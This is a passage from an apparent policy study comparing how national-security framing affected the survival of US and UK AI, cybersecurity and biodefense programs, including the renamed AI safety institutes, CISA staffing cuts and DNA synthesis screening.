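| Part of NSM-25 | Shaw's forecast | What NSPM-11 contains |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Repeal, probably first | A ban on "ideological bias"; nothing on discrimination |
| Testing and risk management | Might survive, though full repeal was possible | Testing by security agencies; a new governance policy to replace the framework |
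| Foreign threats | Continue or expand, naming China more openly | More intelligence work on foreign AI; nothing on investment screening, and no mention of China |
| Infrastructure | Continue or expand | Secure computing facilities for the security agencies; nothing on energy permits or university access |
| Hiring and training | Likely to survive | Special pay, a curriculum and an expert reserve |
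| Skilled immigration | Uncertain | Nothing |

Shaw correctly predicted the direction of most changes. He was wrong to expect more explicit language about China, and Trump did not remove the passages on bias before the rest of the memorandum. Shaw had also allowed that Trump might find it easier to repeal the whole document and write new provisions than to edit the old one, which is what eventually happened. Some omissions matter less than they appear to, because Trump dealt with infrastructure in other documents, including his AI Action Plan of July 2025.

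Shaw made most of these forecasts by comparing each provision with Trump's first-term policies and with Republican opinion. Brookings had used similar reasoning before NSM-25 existed, predicting that a second Trump administration would keep working on extreme harms, such as those involving biotechnology, and pay less attention to civil rights. Both forecasts relied little on the national security label. Every provision of NSM-25 had that label, so it can't explain why some survived and others did not. The clearest example is immigration, which Biden had explicitly called a national security priority. Trump left it out but kept the less contentious provisions on hiring.

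### Why the memorandum outlasted the order

Campaign politics accounts for much of the 501 days. Trump had promised to cancel the order on his first day, and the 2024 Republican platform, as quoted by Shaw, said the order "hinders AI Innovation" and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". The party adopted that platform in July 2024, three months before Biden signed NSM-25, so the platform could not have included a promise to repeal it. Trump could have made that promise later, but the memorandum drew far less public attention than the order, and leaving it in place lost him no support among voters.

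Only the order imposed duties on companies, which supports the same conclusion. Those reporting duties are a useful test of the framing explanation, because they had a security justification and still ended on Trump's first day. That justification was not enough to protect a measure that burdened powerful companies and had become a campaign issue.

A fairer comparison for the framework is M-24-10, the White House budget office's rules for agencies' use of AI outside national security systems. Both documents bound only the government, and both required safeguards for uses that could affect rights or safety. In Executive Order 14179, Trump gave officials 60 days to revise M-24-10 as necessary, but he let the security framework stand until June 2026. That difference is the best evidence in this case that security measures last longer, though the secrecy and lower visibility of security agencies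 may explain it as much as the security framing does.

Civilian agencies still had governance requirements in 2026 because the budget office had replaced M-24-10 with new rules, M-25-21. When Trump rescinded the security framework, he ordered officials to write a successor that was as consistent with M-25-21 as was appropriate, which made the civilian rules the model for the security agencies.

The timing of the replacement also suggests that the importance of military AI can lead a president to replace an inherited policy with his own. By June 2026 the Pentagon was in a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over limits on the use of its models, and both Nguyen and Horowitz saw that dispute as a reason for the new contract clauses. It also gave Trump a reason to write his own policy. NSPM-11 comes close to the pattern of amendment that *Between Two Fires* found for foreign policy orders,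 since Trump rewrote the policy but kept many of its aims.

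## The British and American AI safety institutes and their new names

The British and American AI institutes make it possible to compare an office's work before and after a change of name.

Both governments announced their institutes in early November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The institutes test frontier models with the developers' agreement. Both countries have since changed governing party, and in 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names, Britain in February and the United States in June.

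### Britain's institute under two governments

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded the UK institute, wanted it to explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme dangers, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. By early 2025 the institute's remit covered crime and security, wider effects on society, the risk of AI becoming autonomous, and how well safety measures worked.

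Labour won the July 2024 election, kept the institute the Conservatives had created, and left "safety" in its name for another seven months. The institute survived the change of government without a security label because both parties agreed that Britain should have such a body. Labour's manifesto had gone further than Sunak by promising binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models.

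On February 14, 2025, Labour's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Power had changed hands more recently in Washington than in London. Earlier that week, Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the renaming as part of a British strategy to fall into line with Trump. If so, the security label was meant to please an ally and had little to do with protecting the institute from a future British government.

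### What Kyle kept, dropped and added

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle left to other parts of his department, including a program that funds technical work against discrimination.

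Kyle added a criminal misuse team, which would do research with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not the models could be freely downloaded. Its partners would include the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is part of the Ministry of Defence. Kyle said work with the laboratory was already under way, so the renaming partly publicized existing links.

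Loss of control remained in the British institute's remit. Kyle cited an international expert report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government must not ignore this.

Kyle's accounts of how much had changed do not quite match. At the time of the announcement, he insisted that the institute's work "won't change". His written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), described the priorities as ones the team had "always focussed on". But the letter he sent the same day used the future tense for the exclusion of bias, and his department told reporters that the institute would no longer focus on bias.

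Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, agreed with the written statement, saying that "the Institute's focus from the start has been on security." Meyer replied that Sunak had also asked the institute to study how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services, and that it had invited grant applications on those subjects. Hogarth's claim is defensible if he meant the institute's main priority, but wrong as a description of everything it did.

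Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the narrower scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact called the change another downgrade of ethics.

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was less worried about the missing topics than about the quality of the security work. She welcomed signs that the British institute might examine the dangers of military AI, including cyber vulnerabilities and leaks of sensitive training data. But she feared that superficial tests "under the banner of security" would clear systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships. Yet along with the renaming,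 the British government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. This made the government a partner of a company whose models its own institute might have to criticize.

### Alignment research after the renaming

The renamed AI Security Institute's later work suggests that it still focuses on AI "running amok", though Meyer suspected it had stopped. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend and keeping them under human control. The institute says its grant funding for research into solutions totals more than £15 million, and its own staff also do research.

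It had already opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 each. According to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, the case for the fund used all three framings: it was to serve national security, build public confidence and lead to wider use of AI.

In December 2025 the institute published a report on trends in frontier AI. The wiki article *AI Security Institute* quotes its finding that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work. The report also covered models' ability to copy themselves, which is relevant to loss of control, and included a survey in which a third of British respondents said they had used AI for emotional support. So the institute continued to study some effects on society that had little to do with weapons or crime,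 although Birtwistle's complaint about bias remains valid.

The British institute's overall budget has not grown. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology planned £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. That is a 9 percent cut, and inflation will further reduce the budget's value. The department gives only a total, so it is unclear what share goes to misalignment. The grants do show that a security institute can fund alignment research, and that this one put millions more into it after dropping "safety" from its name.

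### The US institute loses "safety"

The US institute began as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its first task was to agree on voluntary tests and write guidelines. Biden's national security memorandum later gave it a longer list of risks to test for.

The American institute outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, but on June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described CAISI as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

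Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was accusing Biden's officials of disguising regulation as security, which is roughly what some advocates now recommend. In the same statement, he promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI secure by national security standards.

CAISI's duties focused more on security than its name suggested. It would remain the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and run unclassified evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for backdoors and other covert behavior in adversaries' AI systems, compare American and foreign capabilities, and work with the defense, energy and intelligence agencies. Abroad, it was to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help the United States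 dominate international standards.

CAISI's list omitted discrimination, privacy and autonomy, which Biden's memorandum had included. The words "such as" left room for other risks, but "demonstrable" made loss of control harder to include, since in mid-2025 few people could point to a serious case of it. Covert behavior appeared only as something to look for in foreign systems.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the institute's core mission continued under a new name, thanks to support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". MacKenzie was right that the office and its voluntary testing continued. Carvao's reading fits the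 institute's list of duties better, although it understates how many of them concern weapons and foreign threats.

### "Super Intelligence" and a third name

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Within two weeks, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

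Trump defined "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. That definition can include a simple program that scores loan applications, whereas the AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities.

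Lawyers expected the executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" to have little immediate legal effect. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, described the change as linguistic. The law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that statutes, regulations, contracts and grants kept their wording, and that federal law still covered the same technologies. Trump asked his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a statutory definition of the new term within 60 days, but only Congress can enact one.

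Government adoption of the new term was uneven. NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017) by the day after the order. The White House's site, AI.gov, took longer. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) counted 45 uses of "AI" there on October 2 and none on October 29. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still found both terms on State Department and Energy Department pages. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would do the same.

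A reader who judged durability by names alone could conclude from these pages that the government had shut down most of its AI programs in October 2026 and opened new ones.

### What the Associated Press found

The latest name belongs to a weakened office. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, November 8, 2026) that CAISSI received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The center had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was running it on top of his own job.

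Two former officials told the AP that the government had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, had said that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center about six months before, around the time its director was fired. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a desire to have the center's leaders closer to the president's decisions on AI.

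Critics told the AP that political supervision could lead the center to alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others thought that being near the president might bring it more attention and money. Neither the informal reporting nor the planned move rests on legislation, so a later president could end the arrangement without Congress.

The AP found that the center had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it was no longer releasing reports on particular AI systems. Some work has come out since. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a test of AI models' risks in chemistry, which the data company Scale released in October. On November 24 the center asked for comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much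 AI systems add to what people can do. These publications cover how to test models and don't include the results for particular models that Congress had been asking about.

The AP compared this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls and publishes the results. An AI institute that keeps its results private may still be useful to officials and developers, but customers can't act on its findings, and outsiders have trouble judging the quality of its tests.

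### Neither institute has a statute

The UK institute is a directorate of DSIT, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* notes. Kyle could change its name and priorities by announcing the change and informing Parliament. The US institute lacks formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop, though Congress appropriates money for it.

Several bills would fill that gap. On February 26, 2026, Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell reintroduced a Senate bill to authorize CAISI (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan drafted a broad "Great American AI Act" that would authorize $100 million a year for the center in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. It would also override many state AI laws, which makes it much more contentious than a bill about one office.

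Obernolte's separate, narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would rename the office again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would run voluntary tests, classified and unclassified, for risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its director could send advice directly to the National Security Council. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

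The bill would give the center no power to regulate. Governments could not use information that developers shared with the center to regulate those developers. The director could choose whether to publish evaluations, so the recent silence would be legal. The center's duties do not mention misalignment or loss of control, but the director could still choose to study them, because the bill allows evaluations of any relevant AI system and supports standards for robustness and interpretability (the study of how models reach their outputs).

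The main dispute was over money. The bill would authorize $20 million a year, twice what Congress had provided for fiscal 2026. Obernolte himself called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment until the right figure was clearer. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap of 15 on technical experts the center could hire at special pay rates. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

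The law would also expire five years after enactment, although it authorizes money for six fiscal years. Berry and colleagues found that federal programs are most at risk in their first decade, so Congress would have to vote to renew this one while it was still vulnerable.

Both parties supported these measures before anyone presented them as security, which was the test of framing proposed earlier, though these bills allow only a rough version of it. Young and Cantwell first introduced their bill in 2024, when the office was still the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk traces Obernolte's plan to recommendations from a bipartisan House task force in the previous Congress. The word "security" did not create this coalition, though it may have made the latest House bill easier for some members to vote for.

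Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House science committee, and Zoe Lofgren is expected to lead it, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026). The change of party need not hurt the bill, since the June vote was unanimous, but the committee will also be contesting Trump's cuts to research.

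### Why the outcomes differ

| Level | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Outlasted the change of party by seven months | Changed within five months of Trump's return, and again in 2026 |
| Legal instrument | Still a directorate of DSIT, without a statute | Still an office of NIST, without a statute |
| Resources | £60 million a year planned to 2029–30 | $10 million a year and an acting director |
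| Substance | Security, crime and alignment; bias excluded | Weapons, cyber and foreign AI; model reports no longer public |

Neither institute was established by statute, so legal form can't explain the gap. How each is funded probably matters more. British ministers set the UK institute's budget for several years at once, while the American institute depends on a yearly vote. Kasdin associated yearly votes with shorter program lives.

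The difference in size also predates the new names. Britain's institute grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government gave £100 million in 2023. Congress provided up to $10 million when it first funded the American institute in 2024, and the same amount two years later, after the institute had been renamed. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Todd Young, an industry association supporting the Senate bill wrote that the UK institute had ten times the staff and funding of the American one. The American institute is small enough that losing a few people would seriously harm its work.

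Party politics explains the treatment of the word "safety". Labour did not object to it, while Trump's officials associated it with Biden and regulation, and removed it. In 2026, after renaming the American office, Trump's officials fired its first director and left the post empty after the second resigned. Hostility to a Biden-era label does not easily explain this. The Commerce Department and the White House appear to have been competing for control. Trump's June 2026 memorandum had meanwhile given the National Security Agency a leading part in setting test methods for security agencies.

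Only Britain put "security" in its institute's name, but the British institute's money and working research program are weak evidence for security framing. The institute was already much richer than its American counterpart when its name referred to safety, and its planned budget fell after the change. The security label may have given British ministers an acceptable reason to keep paying for research on misalignment while distancing themselves from arguments about bias and free speech. The next British election is due by August 2029, and a change of government then would be the first that the institute has faced under its new name.

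## US cybersecurity programs from Obama to Trump's second term

Cybersecurity policy has a much longer record than either AI institute. In 2013, Barack Obama issued a major order on protecting critical infrastructure from hackers. The presidency has changed party three times since then, and each new president kept most of the cybersecurity orders he inherited. Advocates of national security framing often cite this as proof that security policy lasts.

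The record looks weaker once it includes two programs that Congress wrote into law. The federal cybersecurity agency has lost almost a third of its staff since Trump returned to office, and a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks has lapsed twice. Both programs have held up less well than the executive orders, even though a president can cancel an order in a day.

### Executive orders from 2013 to January 2025

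After a cybersecurity bill failed in the Senate, Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which directed NIST to write a voluntary framework to help companies running critical infrastructure manage the risk of cyberattacks. In 2017 Trump signed Executive Order 13800, which required federal agencies to use the same framework. His first-term White House presented cybersecurity as part of a campaign promise to "keep America safe, even in cyberspace", so he had a stake in work that Obama had started.

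Biden kept both orders. In May 2021, five months after the discovery that Russian spies had entered federal networks through software from SolarWinds, he added Executive Order 14028. It required agencies to encrypt data, check users' identities with more than a password, and buy software that met security standards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to National Cyber Policy in the Trump Administration* (2025), Biden's cyber policies were the most extensive of any president's. They moved responsibility toward the companies that sell technology and away from those that use it.

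| Order | Main content | After the next change of party |
|---|---|---|
| 13636 (Obama, 2013) | Voluntary framework for critical infrastructure | Trump kept it and made agencies use the framework |
| 13800 (Trump, 2017) | Agencies must use the framework, and their heads answer for security | Biden kept it and added detailed technical duties |
| 14028 (Biden, 2021) | Encryption, stronger logins, secure software, a board to study major hacks | Trump kept it, but his officials dismissed the board |
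| 14144 (Biden, January 2025) | Proof of secure software, digital identity, new encryption, AI for cyber defense | Trump amended it after 141 days |

When Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, he left both of Biden's cybersecurity orders in force. Since all three were executive orders issued by Biden, the comparison supports the view that security framing makes policy more durable. But Trump had contributed to cybersecurity policy himself and had not campaigned against Biden's cybersecurity policy.

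That same day, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the board that Biden had set up under Executive Order 14028. The order remained in force, but the board lost its members while it was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

### Why Trump edited Biden's last order

Four days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Biden, 2025), which called China "the most active and persistent cyber threat" to American networks. On June 6, 2025, Trump amended it with Executive Order 14306, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), which repeats that judgment in almost the same words.

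Trump probably chose to edit the order because he agreed with most of it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025) lists secure software development, protection of internet routing and newer encryption among his achievements, all of which Biden's order had covered. Revoking the order would have meant writing these parts again, and few voters had heard of it. Editing it also committed Trump to little, because many of Biden's projects had not started, as the Congressional Research Service noted.

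Trump's largest cut was a Biden rule requiring software companies that supplied the government to attest that they developed their products securely. Trump's White House called the rule "unproven and burdensome", and he replaced it with voluntary guidance from NIST. He also cut work on digital identity, such as driver's licenses stored on phones, because the White House believed it would help people in the country illegally claim public benefits.

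The White House said Trump had redirected AI work away from "censorship", although Biden's section on AI had dealt with cyber defense. Trump kept its provisions on sharing research data and tracking vulnerabilities in AI software. He dropped Biden's instruction to prioritize research on designing secure AI systems and on the security of code written by AI.

One edit mattered more politically than practically. Trump limited cyber sanctions to "any foreign person", which the White House said would prevent their use against domestic political opponents. The Congressional Research Service found no case of the government using them against anyone domestic. The White House also said the change made clear that sanctions did not apply to election-related activities, but the order doesn't mention elections. Trump kept a more consequential change by Biden, who had lowered the threshold for imposing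 sanctions.

Kim and Rubin (2025), in *Cybersecurity Regulation in Flux*, interpret the order as a signal of softer regulation of domestic companies and more attention to national security priorities. Trump could do both because he defined the problem more narrowly, as one of foreign attackers. A policy aimed at foreign attackers can leave alone the companies that sell insecure software.

### The orders of 2026

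Trump later restored some of what he had cut. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use, and foreign governments may already be storing encrypted American data to read later. Biden had wanted agencies to start buying products with quantum-resistant encryption as they became widely available. In 2025, Trump kept a list of suitable products but dropped the requirement that agencies buy them.

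A year later he reversed course. Executive Order 14412, published in the Federal Register in June 2026, calls for agencies' most important systems to use quantum-resistant key exchange by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant digital signatures by the end of 2031. Trump also ordered officials to propose rules that would make contractors meet the new encryption standards by the end of 2030 and accept reports of weaknesses in their systems. The rules are not yet in force, but he was evidently willing to burden contractors when he took the threat seriously. The reversal fits Goldsmith's explanation of continuity, in which a policy returns because the threat remains.

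The same order relies on National Security Memorandum 22, Biden's 2024 policy on critical infrastructure, to determine which agencies should help which industries. Trump ordered a review of that policy in 2025, but officials were still using at least part of it more than a year later.

Trump also brought AI directly into cybersecurity policy. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, treats AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump told the cybersecurity agency to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies. Within days, the agency gave them as little as three days to fix the most dangerous software flaws, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

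### The cybersecurity agency

Trump signed the 2018 statute that created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within the Department of Homeland Security. The agency defends civilian federal networks and helps companies and local governments protect theirs. It had support from both parties, a permanent legal basis and a security mission.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's trouble began with the 2020 election. Trump fired its first director, Christopher Krebs, who had publicly rejected claims of widespread fraud. Republicans also accused the agency of pressing social media companies to remove posts about the election and COVID-19. Supporters of this work saw it as defense against disinformation, some of it foreign, while critics saw it as the government policing Americans' speech.

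*Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reported in April 2025 that CISA planned to remove about 1,300 people, and linked the plan to White House anger over the agency's supposed role in suppressing conservative views. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reported that nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had left or lost their jobs by August 2026. The acting director planned to hire 300 people, fewer than a third of the number who had gone.

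Trump's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from the agency, which could mean 900 more layoffs (Clark and Mannix, 2026, *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*). That is about a quarter of the agency's annual budget when Trump returned to office. Congress has been less willing to cut the agency's funding.

Trump was shrinking much of the federal government at the same time, so anger over speech cannot explain all the losses. The cuts also affected work unrelated to speech. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the agency was sending out fewer alerts and that NIST now analyzes only some newly reported software vulnerabilities. He blamed both changes on reduced staff and money.

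Election security suffered particularly badly. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reported that the government had cut thousands of workers responsible for keeping elections secure. The cybersecurity agency also stopped funding a center that warned state and local election offices about cyberattacks. Protecting a voter database from hackers is ordinary network defense, but the agency's critics associated it with the dispute over social media.

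The statute has protected the agency's name and legal existence, but Trump could remove much of its staff without repealing anything.

### The information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to warn one another and the government about cyberattacks. Companies had worried that sharing such information could lead to lawsuits, antitrust cases or its public disclosure, and the act protects them from these risks. The Senate passed its version by 74 votes to 21, and Obama signed the final text as part of a large spending law.

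Congress set the act to expire after ten years. The protections lapsed from October 1 to November 12, 2025, during a government shutdown, and again from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Congress has since extended the act through temporary funding bills. In early December 2026 it was in force but due to expire again on December 11.

Few members of Congress want the act to expire. The House Homeland Security Committee voted unanimously in 2025 to extend it through 2035, and a Democrat and a Republican have proposed the same extension in the Senate. But Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked a long extension. He wants to add an amendment that would bar officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

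Paul objects to the government's conduct toward social media companies, but the 2015 act does not govern that conduct. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the act with the cybersecurity agency, which has the same initials. One of Peters' bills would rename the act the "Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act", a title that emphasizes security even more, but Paul did not drop his demand.

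The executive orders avoided this problem because they stay in force until a president revokes or changes them. The 2015 act expires unless Congress renews it, so one determined committee chairman can seriously endanger it. Among these programs, whether someone had to act to keep a program going predicted its survival better than whether it rested on an order or a statute.

The lapses have so far done limited harm. Companies may still share information without the act, though with less legal protection. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged companies from starting to share. This suggests that sharing is more durable than the law that supports it, partly because companies benefit from one another's warnings.

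The act's supporters now hope to renew it through the annual defense bill. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that 35 industry groups were lobbying for an extension. The House version of the bill would extend the act through 2035. On December 3, Senate leaders took a step toward combining the defense bill with temporary government funding (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). It was still unclear whether the combined bill would renew the act.

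### Technical work and work on speech

Work on technical standards and the defense of federal networks continued under Trump, while work that Republicans regarded as policing speech did not. Officials had justified both as national security, so that framing alone was not enough to save a program, though it may have helped the technical work. The White House said that cybersecurity was "too important to be reduced to a mere political football", and a president who cancelled the whole policy would have looked careless after the next large hack.

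The pressure to have some cybersecurity policy does not protect each program within it. Trump could weaken the agency and still claim to be tough on hackers because he was also setting deadlines for encryption and repairs. Speech was one vulnerability, but digital identity also became tied up with immigration, and the software requirements imposed costs on companies.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

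Some AI measures closely resemble the cybersecurity programs that lasted. Protecting models from theft and fixing flaws in AI software involve familiar attackers, and agencies already use the methods required. Industry also wants help with these problems. In *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, Geller (2026) reported that infrastructure operators were citing AI threats in their campaign to renew the 2015 act.

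Cybersecurity programs are a poorer precedent for a duty to test frontier models before release. Cyberattacks have identifiable victims and often identifiable culprits, and security specialists have had decades to develop standards. If a model fails unexpectedly, there may be no attacker to blame, and experts may disagree about which test would have caught the problem. Companies also have less reason to want a testing duty than to want protection from lawsuits.

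Mandatory reporting of cyberattacks is a closer precedent for that kind of duty. Congress required it for critical infrastructure in a 2022 law, but the cybersecurity agency missed the October 2025 deadline for the detailed rule. The rule has been under White House review since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times. The duty has not yet taken effect, despite the statute, a visible threat and a security rationale.

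AI offices that study bias, persuasion or disinformation face the same danger as the cybersecurity agency. When Lutnick renamed the US institute, he accused Biden's officials of using national security as a cover for censorship. Advocates could put this work in a separate office to give its opponents less reason to attack the testing of models for hacking or weapons, but that office would be easier to close.

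The older dispute can affect even the AI measures closest to cybersecurity. Daniel wants Congress to update the 2015 act to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. He suggested first renewing the existing act for a few years to give legislators time to write the AI provisions.

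## US biodefense programs and the screening of synthetic DNA

Biodefense is preparation for dangerous outbreaks, whether they come from an attack, a laboratory accident or nature. As with cybersecurity, presidents of both parties have pursued it, and both parties have supported laws on it. But politicians have changed their minds about which kind of outbreak to fear most, and some programs have suffered as a result.

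### Buying vaccines that have no market

In 2004, less than three years after letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, George W. Bush signed the Project BioShield Act, which the Senate had passed 99 to 0. It set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments for use after attacks with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Companies had little reason to develop an anthrax drug that almost nobody would need, so the government promised to buy it.

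Two years later, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act extended this work to natural outbreaks. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an office in the health department that pays companies to develop such products. Obama signed a renewal of the act in 2013, and Trump signed another in 2019.

Congress then let several of the act's authorities expire on September 30, 2023. House Democrats wanted the renewal to address drug shortages too, and the parties could not agree. A large spending deal in December 2024 included a renewal, but Congress dropped the renewal after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the whole deal. As with the 2015 cybersecurity law, an expiry date made a popular program vulnerable to disputes over other issues. BARDA kept operating because Congress continued to fund it.

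In August 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that BARDA would wind down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. During Trump's first term, BARDA had helped pay for Moderna's mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. Developers can redesign mRNA vaccines quickly, which makes them attractive against an unfamiliar pathogen, but Kennedy said the vaccines did not protect well enough against respiratory infections. He moved the money to other kinds of vaccine.

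BARDA still exists because of its statute and yearly funding, but the health secretary could still choose what it paid for. The administration's opinion of mRNA vaccines had changed after years of argument over COVID-19, although the security rationale for mRNA had not weakened.

### Two White House offices

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Obama set up a directorate for global health security and biodefense within the National Security Council. Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, dissolved it in 2018 and moved some of its work into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Tim Morrison, who ran the merged directorate, later argued that the White House had lost no capacity. Biden restored the separate directorate in January 2021. It lost its staff in 2025, and Gerald Parker, the official in charge of biosecurity, left that July.

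Trump's officials closed or emptied the National Security Council's biodefense directorate twice, even though its place on the council gave it about as strong a security label as an office can have. No statute required the directorate to exist, so Congress tried to make the arrangement permanent by creating the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022. The law grew out of a bill by Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican. Biden opened the office in 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired general, but Trump left it unstaffed in 2025.

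The pandemic office had a statute, sponsors from both parties and a recent disaster to justify it, but it still stopped functioning when the presidency first changed parties. Its location helps explain why. Canes-Wrone and colleagues list placement outside the president's own office among the features that protect an agency from presidential control, and Congress had put this one inside. Congress can punish a president by cutting an office's budget, but that doesn't restore the office's staff. The cybersecurity agency also lost staff under Trump, but it had started with thousands and had networks to defend every day, which made it much harder to ignore than a small advisory office.

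### What DNA screening checks

Biologists routinely order DNA online from companies that make the sequence they specify and ship it to them. Before shipping, a company that screens orders compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and verifies who the customer is. If an order matches something dangerous, staff ask whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Laboratories can also buy benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on site, so a complete screening system has to cover those too.

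DNA synthesis companies began screening orders voluntarily in the 2000s. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about synthetic DNA to 2002, when scientists built a working poliovirus from synthetic material. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA using an invented company name. The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010.

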